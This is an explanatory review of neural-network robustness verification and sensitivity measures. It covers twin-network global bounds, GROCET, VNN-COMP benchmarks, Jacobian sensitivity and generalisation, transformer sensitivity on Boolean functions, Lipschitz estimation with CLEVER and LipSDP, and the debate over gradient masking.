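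Cofer uses "robustness" to mean how the system responds to inputs near the edge of its domain. Ducoffe and *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) also call the banded property "local stability", so the aviation usage extends beyond Collins. Comparing an aviation report with an ISO document therefore requires comparing the formulas rather than the names.

### Why a global limit needs two copies of the network

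A car's control system needs a limit before it knows which images the camera will capture. Checking each image as it arrives is too slow for most systems, and it cannot show that the car will still be safe three seconds from now. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, therefore look for the smallest output variation bound β such that

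|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ β for every x and x′ in the domain with L∞ distance at most ε

(They write δ for the radius and ε for the bound.) They illustrate the problem with a tiny network whose two inputs range from −1 to 1:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₂ = relu(−0.5x₁ + x₂)

y = relu(h₁ − h₂)

The relu function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output y ranges from 0 to 1.25 over the whole domain. Analyzing a single copy of the network therefore shows only that two outputs differ by at most 1.25, however close their inputs are.

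A tighter limit requires comparing two inputs at once. One copy of the network receives x, the other receives x′, and a solver maximises the gap between their outputs while keeping the inputs within ε of each other. With ε = 0.1, the largest gap is 0.2, which occurs between the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), with outputs of 0.5 and 0.7. A local check around one known input needs only one copy, because the original output is a fixed number. Around (0, 0), the output can rise from 0 to at most 0.125.

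The two-copy idea came from an earlier verifier, Reluplex, and also works for classifiers. Each relu is either on or off in each copy, so a network with 32 neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations to check. Solvers can skip most of them, but the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Tracking the difference at every neuron

Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed. Decomposition splits the network into small parts, solves each in turn, and passes only the resulting ranges to the next. Linear relaxation replaces the on-or-off choice at each ReLU with linear bounds, which a solver can handle quickly.

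Neither shortcut works well if the two copies are linked only at their inputs and outputs. Decomposition keeps only the first layer's ranges, with h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1.5 in each copy. It loses the information that the inputs were only 0.1 apart, and the resulting limit of 1.5 is worse than the 1.25 from a single copy.

Wang, Huang and Zhu solve this by interleaving the copies, adding a variable at every neuron for the difference between its values in the two copies. In the example, the input to the first relu is x₁ + 0.5x₂, so it differs between the copies by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The same limit applies to the input to the second relu. A relu never enlarges a difference, because it passes on the whole difference if the neuron is on in both copies, none of it if the neuron is off in both, and part of it otherwise. The differences in h₁ and h₂ are therefore at most 0.15 each, and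 the output difference is at most 0.3.

The true limit is 0.2. Decomposition overestimates it by discarding information about how the two neurons are related and treating them as independent. h₁ can rise by 0.15 only if x₂ rises, and h₂ can fall by 0.15 only if x₂ falls, so both changes cannot happen at once.

Relaxation keeps the neurons connected but models each relu less accurately. Under the relaxed rule, if the difference d entering a relu lies between −r and r, the difference leaving it must lie between (d − r)/2 and (d + r)/2. With r = 0.15, a neuron that receives identical values in both copies could return values 0.075 apart, which is impossible in the real network. In the example, this rule limits the difference entering the last relu to 0.25. Since r is 0.3 there, the output difference is at most (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275.

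| Method, with ε = 0.1 | Copies linked at inputs and outputs only | Copies interleaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear relaxation | 2.85 | 0.275 |

All four limits are valid because each method allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. The full algorithm combines both shortcuts, working through overlapping parts of the network two or three layers deep and relaxing most neurons. It handles the rest exactly, because relaxing them could lose the most accuracy.

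### Sizes, bounds and run times

Wang, Huang and Zhu tested the algorithm on networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with a radius of 0.001, and on classifiers of handwritten digits, with a radius of 2/255. For the digits, they treated each score as an ordinary number and limited its change. The table gives the first of the two scores they report for each network.

| Task | Neurons | Reluplex | Exact two-copy method | Interleaved method | Largest change | Proved limit |
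| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel | 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| Fuel | 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| Fuel | 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| Fuel | 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| Fuel | 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| Digits | 1,416 | no result | no result | 4.8 h | at least 0.347 | 0.578 |
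| Digits | 3,872 | no result | no result | 3.3 h | at least 0.453 | 0.874 |
| Digits | 5,824 | no result | no result | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

For the four smallest networks, the proved limit is 13% to 40% above the exact maximum. For larger networks the exact maximum is unknown, so the group searched for a large output change around each example in the dataset. The maximum lies between the largest change they found and the proved limit. For the biggest network, the limit is almost three times the largest change found.

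The fuel results are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the units or scaling of the networks' inputs and outputs. The smallest network's output can change 58 times as much as its input, but the practical effect depends on those units. A limit of 0.07 could be trivial if it is in miles per gallon, or serious if it is a share of the whole range.

### From camera noise to a safety claim

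A limit on output change is most useful when another calculation depends on it, as Wang, Huang and Zhu demonstrated with a simulated car that follows another. A five-layer network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a colour image of 24 by 48 pixels, and a controller sets the following car's acceleration from that estimate and the car's speed. In the simulator's units, the following car is safe while the distance is between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed is between 0.1 and 0.7.

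The algorithm proves that if no pixel value is off by more than 2/255, or about 0.8% of the brightness range, the estimated distance changes by at most 0.0568 for any image in the domain. The network's largest error on clean images in the dataset was 0.0730, so the total error is at most 0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298.

In the last step, the group analyzed the car's motion by looking for an invariant set, a set of distances and speeds that the car can never leave once inside, whatever the permitted errors and the other car's speed. They found that the car always stays safe if the distance error is within 0.14. Since 0.1298 is less than 0.14, they concluded that the system is safe under the assumed perturbation.

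They also attacked the images in more than 1,000 minutes of simulation:

| Largest pixel change | Distance error above 0.14 | Unsafe states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | never | none |
| 5/255 | sometimes | none observed |
| 10/255 | not reported | in about 17% of simulations |

The conclusion is not fully proved because the network's error on clean images, 0.0730, is a measurement. If the error on some unseen clean image were 0.0833, 14% larger, the total would exceed 0.14 and the argument would fail. The limits on errors in the model of the car's motion also come from simulation. The output bound is proved, but only for images within the domain's pixel limits and for a radius that the group assumed rather than derived from a camera's noise.

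For the most critical aviation functions, Cofer would consider only networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. He did not expect camera-based networks to meet the requirements yet.

### GROCET and the problem of loose bounds

The same group soon replaced the optimisation problems with a faster method, GROCET, described in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). GROCET keeps the interleaved copies and works backwards from the output to find linear upper and lower bounds on the output change. It does this with matrix operations, which graphics processors perform quickly. It then tightens the bounds by splitting the problem at selected neurons, according to whether the difference there is positive or negative. A user can stop it at any time and keep the best bound so far.

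On the three networks for digits, GROCET's limits were 6% to 30% lower than before and took less time to compute. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they were far too loose to be useful. For a network with 10,816 neurons and a radius of only 0.001, GROCET took 28 hours to prove that one score could change by at most 848, while the largest change a search found was 1.136. Errors from relaxation build up from layer to layer, and both photograph networks were deeper than the digit networks. Size alone does not explain the loose limits, because the limit was already 261 for a photograph network with 6,352 neurons, hardly bigger than the largest digit network.

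GROCET can also add the size of the proved limit to the training objective, so that the network learns to keep it small. This reduced the limit from 848 to 55.8, but accuracy on new photographs fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. The new limit is still about fifty times the largest change found in the original network. None of these tests used a regression network, so they do not show how GROCET would perform on the distance estimator.

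### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The life estimator is still a standard test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes it, as do Ladner and colleagues, with the same three types of property. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose splitting technique inspired GROCET's, won the 2026 competition overall. Vibecheck, a verifier whose developers had AI write the code, came second.

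A change to the competition's file format may matter more for global limits. The old format could not directly express properties that involve several copies of one network, such as the two-copy problem, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. Ladner and colleagues list several benchmarks that exist only in the new format, including 50 questions about adaptive cruise control and 100 about aircraft collision avoidance. Developers can now compare general-purpose verifiers on problems that previously needed special tools, although the proofs are no easier.

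The competition also includes regression tasks whose inputs describe a scene rather than list its pixels. In one, a generator network produces a road image from a chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier lets these five inputs vary within small ranges and checks whether the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the chosen distance. Five inputs are far easier to handle than thousands of pixels, and the resulting image changes are more realistic than independent pixel noise. The result applies to real roads only to the extent that the generator's images resemble them.

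In another task, a network steers a taxiing aircraft. Its output should change with the aircraft's position, so a fixed limit on variation would be wrong. Instead, the permitted range follows a linear function of the inputs, with a margin on either side, and only outputs outside that range count as errors.

Rounding errors matter when an output is close to its limit, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated neighbourhood. If a counterexample breaks the output limit only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the verifier still earns its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. A developer who relies on a proved limit should leave some margin for rounding errors.

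Describing the input domain more accurately could also help. Separate ranges for each sensor allow combinations that never occur, such as full engine power at a very low temperature. In an undated talk, *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu of Collins proposes using a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points. Current verifiers support such shapes directly. A smaller domain can give a lower limit on output change, but that limit doesn't cover unusual inputs outside the hull.

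In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) argue that formal worst-case guarantees of the kind in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series do not suit typical industrial uses and often fail to show which real disturbances a network can tolerate. They propose simulating realistic sensor faults at increasing severity and plotting how performance declines. They apply this procedure to a network that forecasts penicillin concentration during fermentation.

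Fault simulation suits large networks and gives maintenance staff more practical information than a limit of 848 would. It cannot replace the proof in the car example, because the safety argument there needs a limit that holds for every image, and a set of simulated faults may miss the worst one. Simulation may well be enough for the bearing estimator, whose output goes to maintenance staff on the ground, with proofs reserved for the ranges that sensor tolerances justify.

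Another approach is to choose a model whose properties are easier to prove. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses piecewise polynomials, which a solver can represent exactly, to estimate the remaining life of jet engines. The model's structure keeps its output within a declared range and makes it monotonic if certain conditions hold. Nobody has yet used a solver to prove these properties, and the declared range does not limit how fast the output can change. The rules for approving such software are unfinished. Aviation authorities currently let airlines rely on health-monitoring algorithms only for maintenance tasks that do not affect safety.

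## Average slope and generalisation in image classifiers

A classifier generalises well if it is nearly as accurate on new inputs as on its training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between these two accuracies. A network with 100% accuracy on its training images and 60% on test images has a gap of 40 percentage points. Classical theory predicts larger gaps for larger networks, because more weights can fit more accidental patterns, but in practice larger networks often generalise better.

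Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* whether a network's sensitivity explains its generalisation better than its size does. They measured sensitivity as an average over many images. Among their networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, the one that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

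### Steepness and the number of linear pieces

Their main measure starts from the Jacobian of the class probabilities. The Frobenius norm reduces this table of slopes to a single number:

‖J‖_F = √(sum of all the squared entries)

Novak and colleagues average this norm over the test images, which requires no labels. The norm describes typical changes rather than the largest one. If each input number receives independent random noise with a very small variance σ², the expected squared change in the probabilities is about σ²‖J‖_F².

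For the two-input classifier with scores 2x₁ and x₂, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities is 0.332 at (1, 0) and 0.008 at (3, 0). The Jacobian of the scores has the same norm, 2.236, at both points, so the norm for the probabilities falls only because softmax flattens.

The other measure counts how often the slope changes. A relu network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its input space divides into regions of constant slope. In the small regression network described earlier, moving from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1) switches on one neuron when x₂ reaches 0.25, which changes the output's slope in x₂ from 0.5 to −0.5. Novak and colleagues call each such switch a transition. They counted transitions along a closed path through horizontally shifted copies of each test image, which kept the path close to realistic images.

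### What Novak and colleagues found

In its largest experiment, the group trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. All were fully connected, so each neuron received input from every neuron in the layer before. They had 2 to 65 layers, each with 1 to 65,536 neurons, and the group varied the activation function, the training algorithm and other settings. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data, the group compared only the networks with near-perfect training accuracy, 2,160 for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. Other experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

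Sensitivity depended strongly on where in input space the group measured it. They trained a 20-layer network 128 times on MNIST and followed elliptical paths through its input space. On a path through three training digits, the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between, where the images were blends of digits. It rose less between digits of the same class. On paths through random pixel patterns, it stayed roughly constant. Transitions followed the same pattern. An average over random inputs would therefore be a poor measure of a network's sensitivity to real images.

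The group then compared pairs of networks that differed in a single training choice. Networks trained on true labels had a smaller gap and a lower Jacobian norm than those trained on random labels. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images also lowered both measures, as did using relu instead of an activation that levels off at both ends, and training on small batches instead of the whole dataset at once. The transition count was also lower in every comparison except the one between small batches and the whole dataset.

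On all four datasets, a higher Jacobian norm was associated with a larger generalisation gap across networks of all kinds. The paper supports this with scatter plots but gives no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the link is hard to compare with later results. The number of transitions was not useful for comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch.

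The link was weaker for individual images. Those with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Softmax is flat where the true class's probability is near either 0 or 1, so a low norm can accompany either a confident error or a confident correct answer.

### What the correlation does not establish

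The correlation does not show that low sensitivity causes good generalisation, because the training labels can affect both. A network that memorises random labels must often give similar images different labels, so its outputs must change steeply between them. It also fails on new images despite fitting the training images, because random labels contain no pattern to learn.

A network can also have a small generalisation gap and low accuracy. A network that gives every image the same label has a Jacobian norm of zero and almost no gap, but is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Novak and colleagues excluded such networks by requiring near-perfect training accuracy, so their result does not apply to networks that fit their training data poorly.

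Confidence may explain part of the correlation. A network that generalises well is likely to be confident about more test images, and softmax then lowers its Jacobian norm even if its scores are just as steep. This fits the group's finding that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well.

Novak and colleagues think the link between average slope and generalisation exists because small changes to a natural image rarely change its correct label. They warn against assuming the same link for tasks such as weather forecasting. The link also does not explain why large networks end up less sensitive. Novak and colleagues suggest that large networks have more ways to fit the same data, including more insensitive ones, but they did not test this.

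### A slope at a point and a change over a distance

The Jacobian describes changes only at an infinitely small radius. A function with one input shows how misleading that can be:

f(x) = relu(10(x − 0.05))

At x = 0 the slope is zero, but the output rises by 0.5 when x reaches 0.1. A slope can also overstate the change. At x = 0.06 it is 10, which predicts a fall of 1 if x decreases by 0.1, but the output falls by only 0.1 because it reaches zero and stays there. Averaging slopes over many test images does not remove either error, because each slope is measured at a single point. Finding the largest slope over a whole region would account for the other points, but it is a much harder calculation.

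An average over directions can also hide large changes. At any point, the Jacobian stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions by its own factor, called a singular value. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that a typical network trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input numbers, has only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero. This result is for the layer before the scores, so it is not subject to the limit at the output, where ten probabilities that add up to 1 can respond to at most nine independent directions.

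Suppose 12 of 3072 input directions have equal, nonzero singular values and the rest have singular values of zero. A random perturbation then typically changes the output by √(12/3072), or one sixteenth, as much as a perturbation of the same L2 size along one of the 12. Testing with random noise can therefore make a network look insensitive even when perturbations along a few directions change its output a great deal.

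*Neural Expansion* also tested how far from an image the slope still predicts the network's response. The researchers moved away from handwritten digits until the response and the linear prediction pointed in clearly different directions. After training, the prediction stayed accurate in direction about three times as far along the flattest directions as along the steepest, so slopes become unreliable soonest where the network is most sensitive. The test did not compare the size of the response with the prediction, so predictions of how much the output changes could fail even sooner.

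Measuring changes over a finite distance avoids this problem, but an average can still hide large differences between images. Maheshwari and colleagues found that AlexNet's relative sensitivity averaged about 100 but ranged from 12 to 651 across 16,500 images.

### Does the link hold for newer image classifiers?

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the link between sensitivity and generalisation to convolutional networks. Several methods that improved generalisation also reduced sensitivity. Researchers have since called the average squared Jacobian norm "geometric complexity", as in *On residual network depth* (2025). *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) describes the correlation between geometric complexity and generalisation as strong, but cites Novak and colleagues and a 2023 paper instead of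 testing it again.

A new test gave a less favourable result. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. They checked how well 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap. One was the input-gradient norm, the slope of the training error with respect to the input. They scored each measure with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly.

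| Test images used for the gap | Kendall's tau of the input-gradient norm | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.04 | 52% |
| Corrupted | 0.21 | 61% |
| Sequences of small perturbations | 0.30 | 65% |

On clean images, the ranking was barely better than chance on average, but tau was 0.26 when only the learning rate varied and −0.25 when only weight decay (a penalty on large weights) varied. For one type of network, tau was −0.32, so steeper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

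This limits the 2018 finding but does not refute it. Nakai and colleagues measured the slope of the error on training images, whereas Novak and colleagues measured the slope of the probabilities on test images. Once a network classifies its training images confidently, the slope of the error is close to zero, and differences in that slope between networks probably reflect mostly how completely each has fitted the data. The better results on altered images make sense because the gaps there depend directly on how the network responds to changes in its input.

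Choosing a network by its input-gradient norm also worked fairly well for finding one with a small gap on altered images. On a scale from 0 (the best available choice) to 1 (the worst), this method scored 0.135 on average, compared with 0.178 for choosing by accuracy on clean validation images and 0.394 for choosing at random. However, the uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, and a network with a small gap can still have low accuracy on altered images.

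Deliberately changing sensitivity is a better test of whether it affects generalisation than comparing networks that are already trained. *Neural Expansion* describes such an experiment, although it changed how far an input can move before the predicted label changes, rather than the slope. Training networks to classify perturbed images correctly raised test accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 85.3% to 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Training them to misclassify perturbed images confidently lowered it to 75.2% and 77.9% respectively. The paper presents these results as support for a causal effect, but the evidence is weak. The first method resembles ordinary data augmentation and the second teaches the network wrong answers, so either could change accuracy for other reasons.

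Lower sensitivity does not always improve accuracy. In a regression experiment in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026), a penalty during training cut input sensitivity by about 56% while test error rose by about 2%. That increase in error may be acceptable if stability matters.

Most evidence on very large image networks concerns how their sensitivity is distributed. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) examined pretrained encoders, which turn images into lists of features for other programs to use. CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE were sensitive mainly in a few directions, whereas Barlow Twins was about equally sensitive in many. Training method may therefore matter as well as size. These findings do not show whether the 2018 correlation holds at this scale, and Nakai and colleagues caution that their own results do not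 extend to larger datasets or to transformers.

### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Researchers often study their sensitivity on strings of bits, where the smallest possible perturbation is flipping one bit. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length. Three functions of three bits show the difference:

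| Function | Outputs 1 when | Average sensitivity | Strings with zero sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARITY | the number of ones is even | 3 | 0 of 8 |
| MAJORITY | there are more ones than zeros | 1.5 | 2 of 8 |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 |

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. In 2024, Hahn and Rofin suggested that this is because transformers that compute highly sensitive functions occupy only a small volume of parameter space, the space of all possible weight settings. Vasudeva and colleagues extended the study of sensitivity beyond bit strings. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness.

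Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the explanation in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by examining sensitivity at individual strings as well as on average. They proved that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings at which its sensitivity is low. The weights that compute functions with too few zero-sensitivity strings occupy zero volume in parameter space. This rules out PARITY, as expected, but also FIRST, although its average sensitivity is only 1. The theorem does not rule out MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is higher and grows roughly with the square root of the string's length, because most long strings are far from a tie and so have zero sensitivity. In experiments, transformers learned MAJORITY reliably.

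Kövér and colleagues call the excluded functions "provably unlearnable", which seems too strong a description for practical use. The theorem applies to random starting weights and arbitrarily long strings, and it requires the output to stay a fixed distance from the decision threshold. It does not show that a transformer will fail to learn FIRST on strings of ordinary length. In their experiments, though, the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training.

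This preference helps when inputs become noisy after training. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound that, if each bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. With a 5% chance of each bit flipping, three-bit MAJORITY changes its output at most 7.5% of the time.

Noise during training can make the same preference for insensitive functions a disadvantage. Suppose the true function outputs 1 only for 111, and a quarter of the bits in the training inputs are flipped. When the network receives 111, the probability that the original string was also 111 is 0.75³, or 42%. The best guess is therefore 0 for every input. That function is completely insensitive, and it gives the wrong answer for a clean 111.

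Peters and colleagues found that transformers typically fail in this way on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, but recover functions such as MAJORITY of an odd number of bits, where the best answer on noisy data is also the true function. With moderate noise on a five-bit MAJORITY hidden in 20-bit strings, the median of 300 transformers outperformed the best of 300 LSTMs.

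## Largest and rarest changes in a neighbourhood

A safety argument usually needs either the largest change possible within a stated radius or the probability of an unacceptably large change, and average slopes provide neither. Engineers can sample perturbations at random, search for a harmful one, or prove a limit on the change that any perturbation within the radius can cause. These methods can give widely different results for the same classifier and radius.

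For example, take a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Let x₁ be the average brightness of the left half and x₂ that of the right half, so every image corresponds to a point in the unit square. A small network calculates the score

f = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

and labels the image "bright" if f is above a fixed score of 1 for "dark". If every left pixel is 0.7 and every right pixel 0.3, then f = 1.4 and the margin is 0.4. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1.

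| Method | Result for the largest change in f | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A million random perturbations | about 0.03 | How much does random noise change the score? |
| A search that follows the slopes | 0.2 | How large a change certainly exists? |
| A proof from the layers' weights | 0.4 | What limit can no change exceed? |

The true maximum is 0.2, which a search finds by brightening the whole left half by 0.1. Random noise hardly moves the average of 392 pixels because it brightens some and darkens others. The proof is valid, but its bound is twice the true maximum. In deep networks the gap can be far larger, as GROCET's results on photographs showed.

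### Local Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant L is local if it covers only a chosen region, such as the neighbourhood of one image. For an image x and any perturbed version x′ within distance ε,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L × ε

For a network with one output, L is the largest combined slope in the region. The combined slope is the sum of the absolute slopes for L∞ distances and the square root of the sum of their squares for L2. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extended this rule to networks with several outputs and to the kinks where a ReLU switches and has no single slope.

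Software can get the slope wrong at a kink. The function 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. But Jordan and Dimakis point out that PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. They also proved that for almost every choice of weights, the standard calculation gives only valid slopes.

In the brightness example, f equals 2x₁ where x₁ is larger than x₂, and x₁ + x₂ where it is smaller. The slopes in these two regions are (2, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair adds up to 2, so L = 2 for L∞ distances, and f can change by at most 0.2 within a radius of 0.1.

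The simplest proof multiplies together the most that each layer can enlarge a change. The first layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each of which can change by twice as much as the inputs. The second layer adds the two results, which can double the change again, and relu never enlarges it. The product is 4, so an input change of 0.1 gives the limit of 0.4. For the output to rise by 0.4, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to rise by 0.2, but x₂ would have to rise for the first and fall for the second.

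Because the score for "dark" is fixed, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by L. Using the product of 4 for L gives a guaranteed radius of only 0.1, although the label is safe up to 0.2. With L2 distances and x₁ and x₂ as the inputs, each layer's constant is √2, and their product, 2, is exactly right.

Computing L exactly is impractical for most large networks. Luo and colleagues credit Virmaux and Scaman with showing in 2018 that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every network as size grows. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an approximation of L within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

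The program LipMIP finds the exact Lipschitz constant L for L1 and L∞ distances by treating each ReLU as a switch. It can take exponential time, but a user who stops it early still gets a valid upper bound. *LipBaB* (2021) describes an exact method for any Lp distance. Programs like these are most useful for checking faster methods on small networks.

### How CLEVER estimates the largest slope

CLEVER estimates how far an input must move before the label changes, without running an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed it for networks too large for exact methods. It works as follows:

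1. Take the class the network chose and one rival class, and let g be the gap between their scores.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image. Calculate the combined slope of g at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
4. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point, a, as the estimate of L.
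5. Divide g at the original image by a. If the result is larger than R, use R instead.

To cover every rival class, a user repeats the procedure for each and takes the smallest result.

The fourth step is needed because the steepest sampled point is usually less steep than the steepest point in the neighbourhood. Extreme-value theory says that the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end point:

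probability that a batch maximum is at most y = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c), for y below a

The fit estimates a, the spread b and the shape c together. A statistical test found no significant mismatch for nearly all the images. But a good fit to the sampled maxima cannot rule out a much steeper region too small for any sample to hit.

In the brightness example, the absolute slopes add up to 2 throughout the unit square, so the samples give L = 2 without extrapolation. CLEVER's radius would be 0.4/2 = 0.2, which is exactly right.

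Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks, including three large classifiers of ImageNet photographs. If an attack changes the label at a distance below the CLEVER score, the score must be too high. The table gives average L2 distances for 100 images, with a randomly chosen rival class.

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack's distance |
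| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

These distances are tiny for an image. An L2 change of 0.6, spread evenly over 150,528 input numbers, alters each by about 0.0015. The percentages in the last column are minimum error rates, because a stronger attack could show that more scores are too high. With L∞ distances, none of the scores for these networks exceeded the distances found by the attacks, but the scores were also much further below those distances than with L2. For ResNet-50, the average score was 0.002 and the closest attack averaged 0.012.

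CLEVER did far better than an older method that compares outputs at pairs of random points. On a digit classifier, an attack changed the label at an average L∞ distance of 0.264. CLEVER's estimate was 0.088, while the older method's was 0.982, almost the whole brightness range. Comparing random pairs has the same weakness as adding random noise, because the effects of individual pixels largely cancel out. CLEVER also picks random points, but calculates the slope for every pixel at each one.

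### The dispute over masked gradients

A network can have slopes of zero almost everywhere and still change its output over a short distance. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) builds such a network by rounding each input to one of a fixed set of levels before passing it to an ordinary network. With 255 steps between 0 and 1, the rounding barely affects the network's normal operation, but the output is constant between steps, so every sampled slope is zero. Researchers call this effect gradient masking, whether or not the developer intended it.

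Adding this rounding to the brightness classifier would make CLEVER estimate L as 0 and return its cap, R. Weng and colleagues used R = 5, which is larger than any possible L∞ change to pixels between 0 and 1. But darkening the left half by slightly more than 0.2 would change the label.

CLEVER requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with sudden jumps does not have. To meet this requirement, Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a 784-pixel image contain about 400 million pixel values. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each pixel's range, the chance that any of those values lands on a ramp is about 0.04%.

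Goodfellow also noted that computers store numbers with finite precision, so outputs change in small jumps and very small slopes can be rounded to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is stable or the estimate has failed.

Weng and colleagues replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, arguing that CLEVER is a tool for developers, who know about any rounding step. A developer can keep the rounding when calculating outputs but treat its slope as 1 when calculating slopes, since the rounded image is close to the original. They added that CLEVER uses the scores before softmax, so it avoids the flattening that softmax causes for confident predictions.

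They tested this correction on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two transformations that hide slopes. For randomly chosen rival classes, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with coarser brightness levels and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation made the network look safer. The same paper introduced a version of CLEVER for networks without kinks, which also estimates curvature. Its average scores were similar to the original's, and it depends on sampling in the same way.

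The correction handles the staircase example, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking might be able to remove it. The correction does not help when nobody has noticed the masking, and the Inception-v3 errors occurred without any deliberate masking. CLEVER therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the distance at which the label changes if the steepest slopes resemble the sampled ones, but it cannot support a safety argument that requires a guaranteed distance.

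### Proving an upper limit with LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which computes a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L for L2 distances over the whole input space. Like the two-copy methods for regression networks, it tracks how much each neuron's value differs between two inputs. It combines these differences in a single optimisation problem instead of multiplying the layers' constants.

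Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers can overestimate the constant of the whole network. For example, a network can calculate the absolute value of a number as relu(x) + relu(−x). Each layer has an L2 Lipschitz constant of √2, so their product is 2, although the network's true constant is 1.

Let d be the difference between two inputs, and let a and b be the resulting differences in the two relu outputs. A relu's output never changes by more than its input, or in the opposite direction. Therefore a(d − a) and b(−d − b) cannot be negative. Simple algebra gives

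d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b)

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output change a + b is never larger than d, which proves that L is at most 1. The proof depends on the two factors of 2 on the right. For a real network, LipSDP's solver searches for one such factor per neuron while making L as small as possible. This is a semidefinite program, which gives the method its name.

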